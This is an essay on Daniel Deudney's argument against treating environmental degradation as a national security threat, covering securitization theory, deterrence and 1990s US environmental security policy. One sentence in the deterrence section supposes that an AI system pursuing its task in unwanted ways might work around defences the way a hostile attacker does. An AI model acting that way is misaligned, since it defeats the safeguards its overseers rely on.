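# The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation to National Security

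## What was proposed, and what Deudney objected to

Environmental security is the idea that governments should treat environmental harm as a security matter, whether the aim is to protect the state, its people or the ecosystems that people depend on. American writers took up the idea in the 1970s. By 1990, a United Nations commission, two prominent US senators and some of the richest foundations in the US supported it. That year, the political scientist Daniel Deudney published what became the best-known case against it. Deudney thought environmental degradation was a grave problem, but he objected to the word "security" and to the organizations, emotions and habits of thought he expected it to bring.

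During the Cold War, most American officials and analysts used "national security" to mean possible military conflict between states. Florini and Simmons (1998), in *New Security Thinking*, trace that usage to Realism, the school of international relations that regards war and preparation for war as permanent. According to the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997), American strategy just after the Second World War was based on a broader view of security centred on economic stability, as in the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe, but the military standoff with the Soviet Union displaced that view.

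The definition of security affected budgets. The US National Security Council dealt largely with military questions, and the US government gave out development aid largely on geopolitical grounds. Florini and Simmons observe that people often treat "security" as another word for whatever deserves the state's time, attention and money. Anyone who wanted a government to spend on forests or topsoil therefore had a practical reason to call protecting them a security matter.

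### The proposals, 1977 to 1990

Research on the subject goes back at least to March 1975, when the Stanford Research Institute's Strategic Studies Center issued a technical note, *Observations on Ecology and National Security* (1975). The public campaign began with Lester Brown of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington, whose 1977 paper *Redefining National Security* called on governments to count environmental decline among the threats to a nation. In an interview reported in The World's *Population, food prices and global security* (2013), Brown was still asking for a new definition and still ranking climate change and falling water tables above invading armies as threats.

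In *International Security* in 1983, Richard Ullman proposed defining a threat by its effect on people's quality of life and a government's freedom of choice, whether or not a foreign army is behind it. His definition included resource scarcity, uncontrolled urban growth in poor countries and pressure to migrate. Ullman wanted governments to give such dangers attention and money similar to what they gave military threats. Trenell (2006), in *The (Im)possibility of 'Environmental Security'*, finds that Brown and Ullman both received little attention at first because soldiers, policymakers and the public were too worried about nuclear war.

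The phrase "environmental security" became widely used through the World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future* (1987), usually called the Brundtland report after the commission's chair, Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission asked governments to weigh environmental sources of conflict alongside military ones and to manage shared ecosystems jointly. It also wanted an early-warning system to track soil erosion, migration and the overuse of common resources. It said that the world had spent well over $900 billion on its armed forces in 1985, and that less than one month of such spending would pay for the most urgent work on tropical forests, water, desertification and population.

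The people Deudney would criticize had already raised part of his concern. The commission wrote that there are "no military solutions to 'environmental insecurity'" and that no nation state can deal alone with threats to shared ecosystems. It also quoted a UN expert group's warning that governments might turn to force over resource scarcity because force seems to promise quick results.

Jessica Tuchman Mathews, then at the World Resources Institute and formerly on the staff of the National Security Council, brought the case to the American foreign policy establishment. *Redefining Security* (Mathews, 1989) opened with the claim that "the 1990s will demand a redefinition of what constitutes national security". In her account, environmental decline only occasionally leads directly to conflict. More often it weakens the economy, which then destabilizes the government. She believed that wasteful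 logging and overfishing in the Philippines had helped to bring down the Marcos regime in this way.

Her remedies were civilian ones. She wanted national accounts that register the loss of forests and soils, a State Department reorganized for multilateral diplomacy, and treaties that negotiators could adjust as the science changed. For the near term she asked for four things:

- an end to the production of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by 2000;
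- full support for an existing international plan for tropical forests;
- affordable contraception for everyone who wanted it by the end of the decade;
- a ten-year US policy to raise energy productivity by about 3% a year.

Mathews also recognized that her proposed reforms were comparable to those of the decade after 1945, but that this time there was no great war to force them through and the threats were "diffuse and long term". Deudney would press this difficulty much harder.

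In the same season, the environmental scientist Norman Myers made a similar case in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Trenell recounts that Myers later summed it up in the phrase "ultimate security," meaning that nothing is secure unless the environment is, because all other human activity depends on it.

Two Democratic senators then made proposals based on this language. Al Gore of Tennessee mainly wanted people to notice the problem. In *The Environmental Challenge*, Gore (1989) told an audience at Vermont Law School that people react to sudden changes but miss slow ones, like the frog in the old story that sits still while its water heats, and he called for "a sudden dramatic increase in public awareness". He wrote a World Environmental Policy Act on the greenhouse effect and international cooperation, and proposed a "strategic environment initiative", a name that echoed President Reagan's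 missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

Sam Nunn of Georgia, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, went further in June 1990, proposing to use the military's own resources for environmental work. The *Roanoke Times* (1990) reported that his plan would let agencies move money and equipment from some military programmes into civilian energy technology, and that a Defense Environmental Research Council would oversee the effort. In an editorial, the newspaper welcomed the wider idea of security but argued that the money would achieve more in organisations whose main mission was the environment. Congress adopted a $200 million proposal from Nunn to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

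The term "environmental security" covered proposals that had little in common. The Brundtland commissioners wanted to take money away from armies, while Nunn wanted to give armies environmental work. Deudney's objections to military organizations apply directly to Nunn's plan. Mathews asked nothing of the armed forces, so against her proposal he had to object to the word "security" itself.

### Deudney's two papers

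Deudney was a fellow at Princeton University, where he had written a doctoral dissertation on how thinkers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries expected geography and resources to shape world politics. His paper "The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security" came out in the winter 1990 issue of *Millennium*, an international relations journal. A shorter version for general readers, "Environment and Security: Muddled Thinking", followed in April 1991 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear weapons and other global dangers.

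In a passage of the *Millennium* paper that Trenell quotes, Deudney called the links between environmental degradation and national security "not primarily descriptive, but polemical", meant to stir people into action. He also warned that if every large threat to life became a security issue, "we shall soon drain the term of any meaning".

Deudney starts from the older sense of national security, which he calls security from violence: the protection of a political community from organized violence. His argument in the *Bulletin* article builds on this definition and has five premises.

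1. Environmental harm and organized violence are different kinds of threat. Disease, ageing and accidents also kill people, and nobody regards them as threats to national security. Pollution mostly ignores borders, and very often the people who cause it and the people who suffer from it live in the same country. States wage war on purpose, whereas environmental harm is largely a side effect of other activities.
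2. The organizations that protect people from violence are unsuited to environmental work. Armed forces are secretive, centralized and extremely hierarchical, and they train their members to kill and destroy. Environmental repair means changing how nearly everyone farms, builds and gets rid of waste, and its professional ethic is stewardship.
3. The urgency that the word borrows from war will not last. A mobilized public wants a quick resolution, and what follows is a "cycle of arousal and somnolence" where permanent habits are needed. Crash programmes also tend to be bad ones. Deudney's example is the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, with its synthetic-fuels programme and its tangle of price controls.
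4. National feeling will do damage. It draws its strength from the line between friend and foe, but in environmental matters the enemy is "we", not "they". Americans might come to mind deforestation in Brazil more than the state of their own forests. Agreements would become harder to reach, and in the extreme case a government might treat a neighbour's pollution as grounds for intervention.
5. Environmental decline is unlikely to cause wars between states. Countries can buy the resources they need and seldom gain by conquering them, shared rivers give neighbours reasons to cooperate, and a country in environmental ruin loses the capacity to attack anyone.

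Deudney concluded that harnessing nationalist and militarist sentiment for a "war on pollution" is "unnecessary, dangerous, and probably self-defeating". He considered it dangerous because of what nationalism does to relations between states. He thought it probably self-defeating partly for the same reason, since resentful neighbours sign fewer treaties, and partly because alarm wears off. His claim that it is unnecessary depends on a further premise, outside the five, that ecological awareness already has strong motives of its own, among them health, property values, beauty and concern for future generations. He held that environmentalists should build on those motives, but offered no evidence that they are strong enough. If he was wrong, a campaigner might reasonably accept some danger to use a word that motivates people.

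Deudney's argument would also fail without the premise about war. He defines national security by organized violence, so anything that regularly caused wars would qualify under his own definition. If environmental decline did so, the link to national security would be sound even if he were right about armies, alarm and nationalism. He therefore had to argue that it does not, and he gave about half of the *Bulletin* article to this. *On the Threshold* (Homer-Dixon, 1991), an early study of how environmental change might produce violent conflict, cites the *Millennium* paper as the sceptical view.

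Deudney thought that wars over resources and pollution were unlikely, but that they would become more likely if governments came to see environmental decline as a national security threat. On this view, the campaign for environmental security could help cause the wars that some of its supporters wanted to prevent.

Deudney conceded that war and preparation for war harm the environment, citing the defoliation of Vietnam, the toxic and radioactive waste from making nuclear weapons, the oil spill in the Persian Gulf and the possibility of a nuclear winter. He also accepted that armed forces use up resources that could go to environmental repair. But he argued that most degradation has other causes, and that nothing guarantees governments would spend savings from weapons on forests or rivers. He was also not convinced that they had to cut military budgets to afford the repairs. This somewhat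 weakens the Brundtland commission's argument. Its comparison with a month of military spending is vivid, but gives no reason to think governments would redirect the money.

Deudney shared a concern for clear concepts with the security scholar Stephen Walt, who argued in 1991 that the field should keep to the study of war. But unlike Walt, Deudney was not defending the traditional military agenda. He thought the nation state enjoyed more prestige than its record deserved, and he wanted environmentalists to challenge it openly. He wrote that environmentalism is itself a threat to "national security attitudes and institutions", and that environmentalists who put on the "blood-soaked garments of the war system" betray their own values.

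*Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a look back at the exchange from the think tank Center for a New American Security, declared Mathews the winner because Congress and the executive branch increasingly required defence planners to take the environment into account. That is good evidence that the label caught on, but Deudney had predicted that it would do harm, not that it would fail to catch on.

### Securitization

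Scholars now usually discuss this worry in terms that Deudney did not have. The terms come from the Copenhagen School, the group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver that developed the theory of securitization. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The referent object is what the speaker says needs protection from the threat, such as a state, a people or humanity. To desecuritize an issue is to return it from emergency treatment to ordinary politics.

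Suppose a town's reservoir is running low. The council would ordinarily argue about water prices and hosepipe bans, then vote. Instead, the mayor announces that the town will not survive the summer unless she can cut off any user at once, without a vote. If the residents accept this, she has securitized the water supply, and the town is the referent object, meaning the thing whose survival is said to be threatened. If she had named the local farms or the fish in the river instead, she would probably have gained different powers. If the residents don't accept her claim, her attempt to securitize the water supply has failed. When the rains return and the council goes back to arguing about prices, it has desecuritized the issue.

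Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. When a state representative says it, the state claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Wæver shares Deudney's doubts about applying the word to the environment. It still evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which he thinks is "not always an improvement". He also criticizes Ullman and Mathews, whose articles are full of phrases such as "not only" and "more than", which he takes as a sign that they borrowed the traditional concept of security uncritically and merely extended it to new fields.

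Trenell uses this theory to interpret the whole dispute, and Deudney's comment about a polemical device fits it well. But Deudney wrote about five years before Wæver's essay, and the two disagree about what kind of mistake the environmentalists made. Deudney believed that whether something threatens national security is a matter of fact, and that environmental degradation does not. For Wæver, an issue becomes a security problem when elites declare it to be one, so the declaration can be unwise but not false in the way Deudney thought it was.

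## Whether environmental harm is the same kind of threat as an attack

Deudney writes in the *Bulletin* that calling environmental degradation a threat to national security can be useful if the degradation resembles organized violence. He thinks the comparison fails on four counts. Three concern the threats themselves, namely their type, their scope and source, and whether anyone intends them. The fourth concerns remedies, specifically whether the organizations that handle violence are suited to environmental work.

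### Type

Deudney keeps earthquakes and hurricanes out of national security, along with disease, ageing and accidents, because he worries that including them would drain the term of meaning and because people don't ordinarily use it for them. People call earthquakes and hurricanes natural disasters, for example, however much they destroy.

Official usage, at least, has changed. Bergen and Garrett (2005), in *Report of the Working Group on State Security and Transnational Threats*, found that the national security strategies American presidents had sent to Congress since 1987 frequently included environmental degradation and infectious disease, along with drug trafficking and even trade imbalances. The 2010 strategy grouped climate change and pandemic disease with nuclear weapons and violent extremism, according to *Is Climate Change a National Security Issue?* in Issues in Science and Technology.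 Deudney could fairly answer that these documents are examples of the loose talk he criticized, and Bergen and Garrett give him some support. Members of their group who had served in government said that, terrorism aside, the new thinking had made very little difference to what security institutions did.

The worry that the term would become useless is a good objection to a definition with no threshold, but a definition can have a threshold without mentioning violence. Bergen and Garrett's group, which had commissioned a background paper on Deudney's argument, tried to write such a definition. The group asked whether a danger could do extraordinary damage to goods such as prosperity, public well-being or the continuity of government. It used four indicators, none of which refers to intention: the scale of the impact, the speed and mobility of the threat, how long the threat and its effects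 last, and whether the country can respond adequately.

The group applied these indicators to a wide range of dangers and decided that four needed national security attention: conventional terrorism, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, highly infectious pandemic disease, and American dependence on foreign oil. It considered global warming but did not include it. The group called its indicators "rough-and-ready" and its members disagreed about some results, so the list is weak evidence about any particular danger. It does show that a definition can include a disease without including most other dangers, and that environmentalists who drop the requirement of violence may still not get environmental harm counted as a security threat.

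### Scope and source

The concept of national security depends on a distinction between a nation and the danger it faces. Pollution rarely fits that distinction, and because polluters and victims are so often in the same country, Deudney thinks even "international" is usually the wrong word for it. A contributor to *A New Vision of National Security*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that climate change doesn't fit the idea of an external threat for any country with a long history of burning fossil fuels.

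Hough (2026), in *Securitizing the Environment in Human Terms*, lists Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives among the states that rising seas may submerge. Their own emissions are tiny, so the danger comes almost entirely from abroad, and it could end the state altogether, which many invasions would not do. Deudney's claim about the source of environmental harm therefore holds well for the United States, whose debate he was joining, but poorly for Tuvalu.

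The point about polluters and victims sharing a country has another weakness, since rebels and their victims share one too, and civil war is plainly organized violence. So a domestic origin alone cannot exclude pollution from national security, even under Deudney's definition. A better contrast with rebellion is that the polluter and the victim are often the same person, as when drivers breathe exhaust fumes.

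Dyer (2001), in *Environmental security and international relations*, argues that the environment is not a threatening "other", because people are threatening it. States can still see one another as threats to "their" environment, though Dyer thinks this territorial view does not work for global problems. Dyer would nevertheless keep the link with security, reasoning that a full idea of security must cover whatever makes people insecure. Deudney would presumably reply that this is too broad, since unemployment also makes people insecure.

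### Intention

Third, Deudney contrasts wars, which are planned, with environmental harm, which is largely a side effect. He allows one exception, when a military deliberately alters the environment as a method of war.

The victims are equally dead either way, so it takes some explaining why intention should matter. Wæver offers an explanation, starting from Buzan's remark that environmental threats are generally unintentional. That makes them no less serious, Wæver says, but it does take them out of "the realm of will". In his account, security has conventionally been about one will trying to override another. He takes the pattern from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war, who defined war as violence meant to make an opponent do what we want. It has four steps:

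1. One state challenges another's power to govern itself.
2. The other resists, because a state that gives way on this has stopped being sovereign.
3. Each side's effort forces the other to do more, so both tend towards the most they can do.
4. Either the challenged state holds out and the challenger has to recognize it, or it loses and submits.

Armies are the usual means, but Wæver considers this a historical coincidence. Economic or political pressure could follow the same four steps. Acid rain cannot involve even the first step, because nobody is using it to impose anything, and it will not fall harder if a government resists.

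Wæver makes this point to explain why the phrase "environmental security" departs further from older usage than it seems to. He says it is not an argument against environmental security. His own theory would hardly support one, since under it, elites can declare an unintended harm to be a security problem. The word "security" has usually meant a contest of wills, so officials are likely to think in those terms when they hear it.

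One way to prevent an attack is deterrence, which means threatening to retaliate if it happens. Deterrence requires an opponent who can choose whether to act, who hears and believes the threat, and who has something to lose. The opponent must also believe that holding back will keep them safe, or they have no reason to do so. Retaliation cannot undo the harm, so its main use is to make the next threat believable.

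Smoke meets none of these conditions, but the people who run the factory meet all of them, and governments regularly deter polluters with fines. Deterrence can therefore work against a side effect. Pollution differs from an attack in what happens after a defence succeeds. An attacker wants the damage, so an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another. A factory owner wants to sell steel and, once the chimney has a filter, has no reason to find another way to expose the neighbours to soot. Ordinary pollution does not work around defences, though an AI system pursuing its task in unwanted ways might, so a hostile human is not strictly necessary.

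Deterrence can fail even when a threat is intentional. Bergen and Garrett point out that the military power the United States built up during the Cold War did not deter al-Qaeda.

### A power plant and a missile

Suppose country B has a coal-fired power plant near its border with country A, and smoke from the plant kills ten people a year in A. One day B also fires a missile into A and kills five.

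The plant kills twice as many people as the missile in the first year, and a hundred people within ten years. If deaths were all that mattered, A's government should worry more about the plant.

Unless someone cleans up the plant or shuts it down, it will kill about ten more people next year, however A responds. A can predict much less from the missile. It shows that B is willing to kill, but the next attack might kill nobody or five thousand people, depending partly on how B interprets A's response.

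A has several possible responses, and they work very differently in the two cases.

| A's response | Against the power plant | Against the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Pay B to install filters, or pay B to stop firing | Prevents most of the deaths, and B keeps its electricity | Teaches B that killing people earns money |
| Threaten to strike back | Might frighten B into closing the plant, but risks a war and costs B its electricity | Gives B a reason not to fire again, if B believes the threat |
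| Destroy the plant or the launcher | Stops the smoke until B builds another plant, and probably starts a war | Stops attacks from that launcher, but B may have others |
| Do nothing | Ten more people die each year | B may conclude that it can fire again |

Payment, the best response to the plant, may be the worst response to the missile. According to CNAS's summary of the longer *Millennium* paper, Deudney draws a similar contrast between military balancing, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and environmental work, which aims to leave both sides better off.

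Changing one fact at a time shows what causes the difference. If the missile had been a misfire, and B apologized at once and let A's inspectors in, the explosion and the five deaths would be the same, but A would have little use for retaliation. It would want B to have safer launch equipment, and paying for some of it might be sensible. If B ran its plant only when the wind blew towards A, because it hoped to empty A's border towns, it would be using the smoke as a weapon. Paying B would then reward the attack, and B would soon find a way round any filter.

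In the example, B's intentions make a real difference to how A should respond to each danger, but they don't make the ten deaths a smaller loss than the five. A government would be making a bad mistake if it spent heavily on missile defence and nothing on filters simply because it classed only the missile as a security threat.

Attacks and environmental harm also differ in speed, which people easily confuse with intention. Floyd (2024), in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, uses incoming ballistic missiles as her example of a threat that leaves no time to try diplomacy first. A dam about to burst upstream leaves no time either, even if nobody meant any harm. Part of the case for emergency powers against an attack rests on the need to act quickly, and that part also applies to fast environmental disasters.

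### Judging a threat by its effects

Ullman's definition of a threat to national security does not mention intention. As Florini and Simmons quote it in the Carnegie Endowment's *The New Security Thinking* (1998), such a threat is an action or sequence of events that threatens either to degrade the quality of life of a state's inhabitants "drastically and over a relatively brief span of time" or to significantly narrow the choices open to the government or to private people and groups within the state.

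Ullman's definition is stricter than Deudney's warning about an empty term would suggest. The power plant in the example does not qualify as a security threat, because ten deaths a year are not a drastic and rapid decline in a nation's quality of life and do not limit the choices of A's government. The missile also fails the first test, since it kills only five people. It may well pass the second, because a government that fears another missile has fewer choices. An opponent's will therefore matters under Ullman's definition, because coercion works by taking choices away.

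The words "relatively brief" in Ullman's definition also cause problems for environmentalists. A hurricane is fast enough to qualify, but soil erosion and most of climate change are too slow, and would count as threats only if they narrowed people's choices. Florini and Simmons name Ullman as perhaps the most notable of the writers who later narrowed or retracted such redefinitions of security.

Writers on human security, which focuses on protecting people instead of states, make a simpler argument from the number of deaths. Hough says pollution kills over 10 million people a year, about a hundred times as many as war, terrorism and other political killings together. That implies about 100,000 deaths from political violence. Hough later puts war and terrorism at around 60,000 a year, and the narrower category may explain the gap. Hough cites a 2022 study in the medical journal *The Lancet*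 for the pollution deaths but gives no source for the 60,000. Even if political violence killed ten times as many people as Hough says, pollution would still kill far more.

But the size of the gap in deaths does not refute Deudney, who knew that disease kills far more people than war and still listed it among things that are not security threats. Yearly deaths also understate the danger of violence. They leave out the risk of nuclear war, and they may be low partly because governments spend so much on preventing attacks.

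The figures are much better evidence about priorities. Hough argues that political action could prevent most of the pollution deaths, while war and terrorism still dominate government budgets. If so, many governments are spending their money badly, whether or not they call pollution a security threat. *Ecological Security* describes the human security case as going further and holding that millions of deaths a year are enough to merit emergency treatment, which need not be military. Anyone who accepts this has a different idea of security from Deudney's, so the two sides are no longer disagreeing about what pollution is like.

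### Knowing harm

The term "side effect" fits the early years of a harm better than the later ones. Suppose that A's doctors send B the figures for deaths from the power plant, and B's own scientists confirm them. Filters would be cheap, but B decides not to install them. B still doesn't want to kill anyone in A, but every later death follows from a decision that B made knowing the result, and few people in A would still call it an accident.

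Deudney contrasts planned wars with unintended pollution, but this case fits neither category. Hough notes that the writer Rob Nixon has popularized the term "slow violence" for environmental harm that builds up gradually and out of sight. The term fits B's refusal fairly well but is a rather poor fit for the plant's first years, when nobody knew about the deaths.

Floyd's division of threats into three kinds is more useful here. Some threats are intended by an agent, such as terrorism. Others are caused by an agent unintentionally, and Floyd includes climate change among these. The third kind, such as natural disasters, involves no agent. All three can justify emergency measures in her theory, because its conditions can be met without an enemy. In *Symposium introduction*, she requires a real danger to the survival or essential character of something worth protecting, and sets further conditions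 about sincerity, proportion and the chance of success.

Once B knows what it is doing, A can also try to deter it by threatening tariffs or a lawsuit, both of which B can avoid by installing the filters. This works because one government controls one plant. Climate change is harder, as Francis explains in a thesis on moral philosophy. People cause and foresee this disastrous harm, but no single agent seems to be the right one to hold accountable because the damage comes from the combined actions of very many. A polluter that knows about the harm can therefore become something like an opponent, but only if its victims can identify it.

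Military threats are also less clearly intentional than Deudney suggests. Rataj, in a thesis on Floyd's theory, stresses how hard it is to read an adversary's intentions. Two states that both want only to be safe may each buy weapons, and each may take the other's purchases as a sign of aggression. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to an arms race or even a war that neither side wanted. Everyone counts this danger as a security problem, even though nobody set out to cause harm. As in an ordinary attack, each side is watching the other and responding. That interaction seems to distinguish the threats Deudney had in mind better than malice does, and most pollution doesn't involve it.

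### How much depends on the definition

CNAS complains that Deudney simply assumes that a definition of national security based on organized violence will always serve states best. The complaint fairly describes his discussion of disease and accidents, which depends heavily on how people already use the term.

The criticism is less fair to his point about intention, which does not depend on the word "security". He claims that some dangers come from people who respond to our defences and others do not, and that a measure which helps against one kind can make the other worse. This is a claim about the world, and the power plant example supports it.

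But without the word, the claim no longer helps decide which dangers should be called security threats. Towns put police and fire brigades under "public safety" even though they do different work, since police deal mostly with people and fire brigades mostly with accidental fires. A government could likewise have two branches of security work, one for opponents and one for everything else.

The political scientist Marc Levy came close to this view in 1995. He accepted that a threat to national security need not be military if external action drastically degraded some of a nation's most important values. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, he ranked acid rain very low because he did not consider trees and sport fishing vital interests, and he thought ozone depletion and catastrophic warming came closest to being direct threats to the United States. But he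 thought that calling even these two security threats would change neither the analysis of the problem nor the remedy.

If Levy was right about that, calling ozone depletion a security threat does not by itself lead a government to choose the wrong remedy. To make his case, Deudney has to show that when a government calls the environment a security matter, it starts to use the people and methods it would use against an enemy.

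## Whether security organizations suit environmental work

As Deudney argues in his fourth dissimilarity, most citizens delegate national defence to organizations "far removed from the experience of civil society", whose specialists use expensive equipment that the rest of the country never has to understand. Citizens cannot delegate environmental repair in the same way, because much of it requires them to change how they work. For example, farmers would have to plough differently to reduce soil erosion, even if the military ran the effort.

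Secrecy and hierarchy suit defence for reasons that mostly don't apply to pollution. An army hides its plans because an opponent would exploit them. Pollution involves no such opponent, and people downstream of a polluted river need to know what is in the water. A general can give orders to soldiers, but has no such authority over farmers.

If Deudney is right, security organizations given environmental work will probably either do it badly or make it more like their usual work. The United States has tested this since 1991.

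### Orders and prices

Richard Moss, another critic of environmental security, extended the worry from armies to central government in general. In a passage that Wæver quotes, Moss accepted that powerful, autonomous state organizations are the right response to organized violence. By the same logic, a government that sees pollution as a security threat will put a strong central regulator in charge of it. Moss thought this was usually an inefficient way to handle environmental problems, especially global ones, and warned that it might even militarize them.

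Moss's warning therefore applies even to a government that keeps its soldiers out of environmental work. Exceptions to the warning are also easier to find. Fairly few chemical companies made the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer, so governments could deal with most of the problem by regulating those companies, without persuading every refrigerator owner to change their behavior. Central control works much less well when millions of people have to change what they do, as with soil erosion.

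Barry Buzan preferred to treat the environment as part of economic policy. He wanted producers, consumers, tax officials and economists to count environmental costs in their ordinary decisions, and thought this might work better in the long run than "arming the state with emergency powers derived from an analogy with war".

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the government wants to halve the total. The first factory can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne and the second for $50. If the government orders each to cut 50 tonnes, the first spends $500 and the second $2,500, or $3,000 in all. If it instead taxes emissions at $30 a tonne, the first factory cuts all 100 tonnes for $1,000, because paying the tax would cost it $3,000. The second keeps emitting and pays the tax. Total emissions fall by the same amount as under the order, but the cost of cutting them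 is a third as much, and officials don't need to find out which factory can cut more cheaply.

A government would still have to measure the smoke, collect the tax and set a rate high enough to matter, which may be politically harder than announcing an emergency. Buzan acknowledged that the security label was useful for signalling danger and priority, and he expected it to persist. But his proposal was practical, and in 1990 Congress adopted a similar method for acid rain, letting power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide.

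### The American policy begins

For most of the 1980s, security officials disliked the idea of non-military threats. Wæver explains that they had some reason to, since a broader definition of security implied that the armed forces were getting too much of the money. After the revolutions of 1989 they began to welcome the idea, which gave them a continuing purpose and gave strategic analysts a subject to study. Late that year *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, published a special issue that covered the environment, migration and drugs. James Baker, the US secretary of state, called environmental problems "threats to the security of our citizens".

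Environmental security entered official strategy in August 1991, in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States*. President George H. W. Bush's administration listed the "environmental security of the planet" among its goals, but under the heading of a healthy and growing economy. It discussed ozone depletion, deforestation and climate change in the chapter on its economic agenda rather than the one on defence. Although the administration said that environmental stress was already contributing to political conflict, its first use of "environmental security" was closer to Buzan's proposal than to what Deudney feared.

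Congress gave the armed forces a more direct role in environmental research through the Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program. The program began as Nunn's plan to use military resources for this research, which he and Gore introduced as a bill in 1990. Congress allocated over $420 million to it, beginning in 1992, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that surveyed the field in 1995.

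Gore became vice president in January 1993, and the Clinton administration soon created several offices. Sherri Goodman became deputy under secretary of defense for environmental security, and Timothy Wirth, a former senator, became under secretary of state for global affairs. The National Security Council got a directorate for the global environment. In the preface to the White House's *National Security Strategy* (1995), President Clinton wrote that large-scale environmental degradation "threatens to undermine political stability in many countries and regions".

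In January 1995, officials from several agencies met at the Wilson Center and described what they were doing. Their accounts had little in common.

| Agency | Work its officials described |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | Obeying environmental law, keeping access to land, air and water for military use, protecting troops and equipment, studying how the environment contributes to instability |
| Energy Department | Cleaning up after the manufacture of nuclear weapons, which took over a third of its budget; developing cleaner cars and industry; reducing oil imports |
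| Environmental Protection Agency | Cross-border air pollution, sewage on the Mexican border, water in the Middle East peace talks |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Effects of the environment on military operations, contamination from weapons and industry, nuclear dumping, warnings of disasters |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Resource scarcity and ethnic tension, territorial disputes, information networks for humanitarian crises |

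Kenneth Thomas of the State Department said he was fascinated that the environmental, energy and intelligence agencies had given three very different views of environmental security. He thought many environmental problems clearly affected the national interest, but that it was still unclear whether they affected national security.

The agencies mostly defined the term by what they already did. The Energy Department took it to mean nuclear waste and oil, and the Defense Department bases and training grounds. Theodore Constantine, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, told the meeting that his agency had no dedicated effort to study whether environmental degradation leads to instability or conflict. Clinton's preface used this link to justify the policy. The administration had started to study it elsewhere, in a State Failure project that was assembling forty years of worldwide data to learn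 what precedes the collapse of governments.

William Wood, who ran the State Department's office for geography and global issues, nearly agreed with Deudney about secrecy. His bureau believed that analysts could study most international issues best from public sources, and that governments should not casually turn such issues into "another new intelligence problem".

### Cleaning up the bases

The best evidence against Deudney concerns the armed forces' own land. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the armed forces looked after nearly 25 million acres in the United States. An organization with that much land affects the environment whatever anybody calls it, and civilians cannot easily clean up a firing range while soldiers are using it. Hierarchy also helps, because a commander who wants a base to stop pouring solvent into the ground can order everyone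 on it to stop.

Goodman's office described its mission as "compliance, conservation, cleanup and pollution prevention plus technology". William Perry, the secretary of defense, gave military reasons for the work, saying it protected troops and their families from hazards where they lived, preserved the land troops needed for training, and would save on clean-up costs later.

These are good reasons, and they weaken Deudney's claim that military organizations and environmental work are opposites. But the military did not need the idea of environmental security to act on them. "Compliance" means obeying environmental laws that already existed, and any large landowner has a duty to clean up its waste. The clean-up is therefore weak evidence that the armed forces should do environmental work for anyone else.

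Security organizations did do some environmental work abroad. American officers worked with their counterparts in the former Soviet bloc on environmental problems, and the Defense Department began a joint programme with Canada and Australia. James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, suggested to the head of Russian intelligence that they swap photographs to help with water pollution, since the Americans had the best pictures of Lake Baikal and the Russians had the best ones of the Great Lakes. Being security organizations was an advantage here, because the two former enemies had photographs to trade that no environmental ministry had. The Wilson Center's survey lists many such projects but gives few measurements of what they achieved.

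There was also a political argument for using the military. Matthew (2000), in *The Environment as a National Security Issue*, quotes an editorial in *World Watch* magazine suggesting that "it may be politically easier to shift spending inside the military" than to take the money away. This argument does not depend on soldiers being especially good at environmental work. If Congress will pay for research on cleaner technology only when the Pentagon runs it, having a somewhat unsuitable organization run the research may be better than not doing it at all.

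### Spy photographs for scientists

Intelligence agencies had spy satellite images that environmental scientists badly wanted. In 1992, at the request of Gore and CIA director Robert Gates, the government set up an Environmental Task Force to find out whether scientists could use these images, which the satellites had collected for other purposes. The task force gave selected scientists access to the secret archive.

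In February 1995, Gore announced that the government would begin to declassify 860,000 satellite photographs taken between 1960 and 1972. The National Archives and the US Geological Survey would distribute them, and the public would be able to see them free on the internet. The first civilian Landsat satellite did not start photographing the Earth until 1972, so the collection let scientists measure changes to forests, deserts and ice from an earlier starting point.

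Later releases have produced clear scientific results. In 2019, Joshua Maurer and colleagues used film from another series of American spy satellites to measure 650 Himalayan glaciers, and found that the glaciers lost ice about twice as fast after 2000 as in the previous 25 years.

Deudney counts expensive, specialized technology among the features that make armed forces unsuitable for environmental work. He was wrong in the case of monitoring, because photographing the whole planet from orbit takes a great deal of money and expertise, and the security agencies had already paid for that capability.

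But he was right about secrecy. The photographs were of little use to science until the agencies released them, and by then the newest in the 1995 release were over twenty years old. Matthew notes that several projects were well advanced by 1996 but that problems over what to declassify persisted. The agencies sometimes found a way around this. During the 1993 floods in the American Midwest, they gave relief workers detailed computer drawings, based on satellite images, that could show where the water was without revealing how good the camera was.

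### Who benefited

Rita Floyd studied the American policy from 1993 to 2009, partly by interviewing the officials who ran it. *Security and the Environment* (2010) revises the theory of securitization to account for a government's motives. The Copenhagen School asks whether an audience accepts a claim that something is under threat. Floyd instead looks for a change in behaviour that the relevant agent justifies by citing the threat, then checks whether that behaviour matches the claim.

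If the two match, the referent object benefits, and Floyd infers that the speaker intended to protect it. If they don't match, the speaker usually benefits instead, for example by gaining a reason to exist or keeping its funding. Floyd calls these "referent object benefiting" and "agent benefiting" securitization. When a mayor wins emergency powers to save her town's reservoir, her securitization benefits the town if she uses them to repair leaking pipes, but it benefits her if she uses them to hire more staff for her own office while the water keeps falling.

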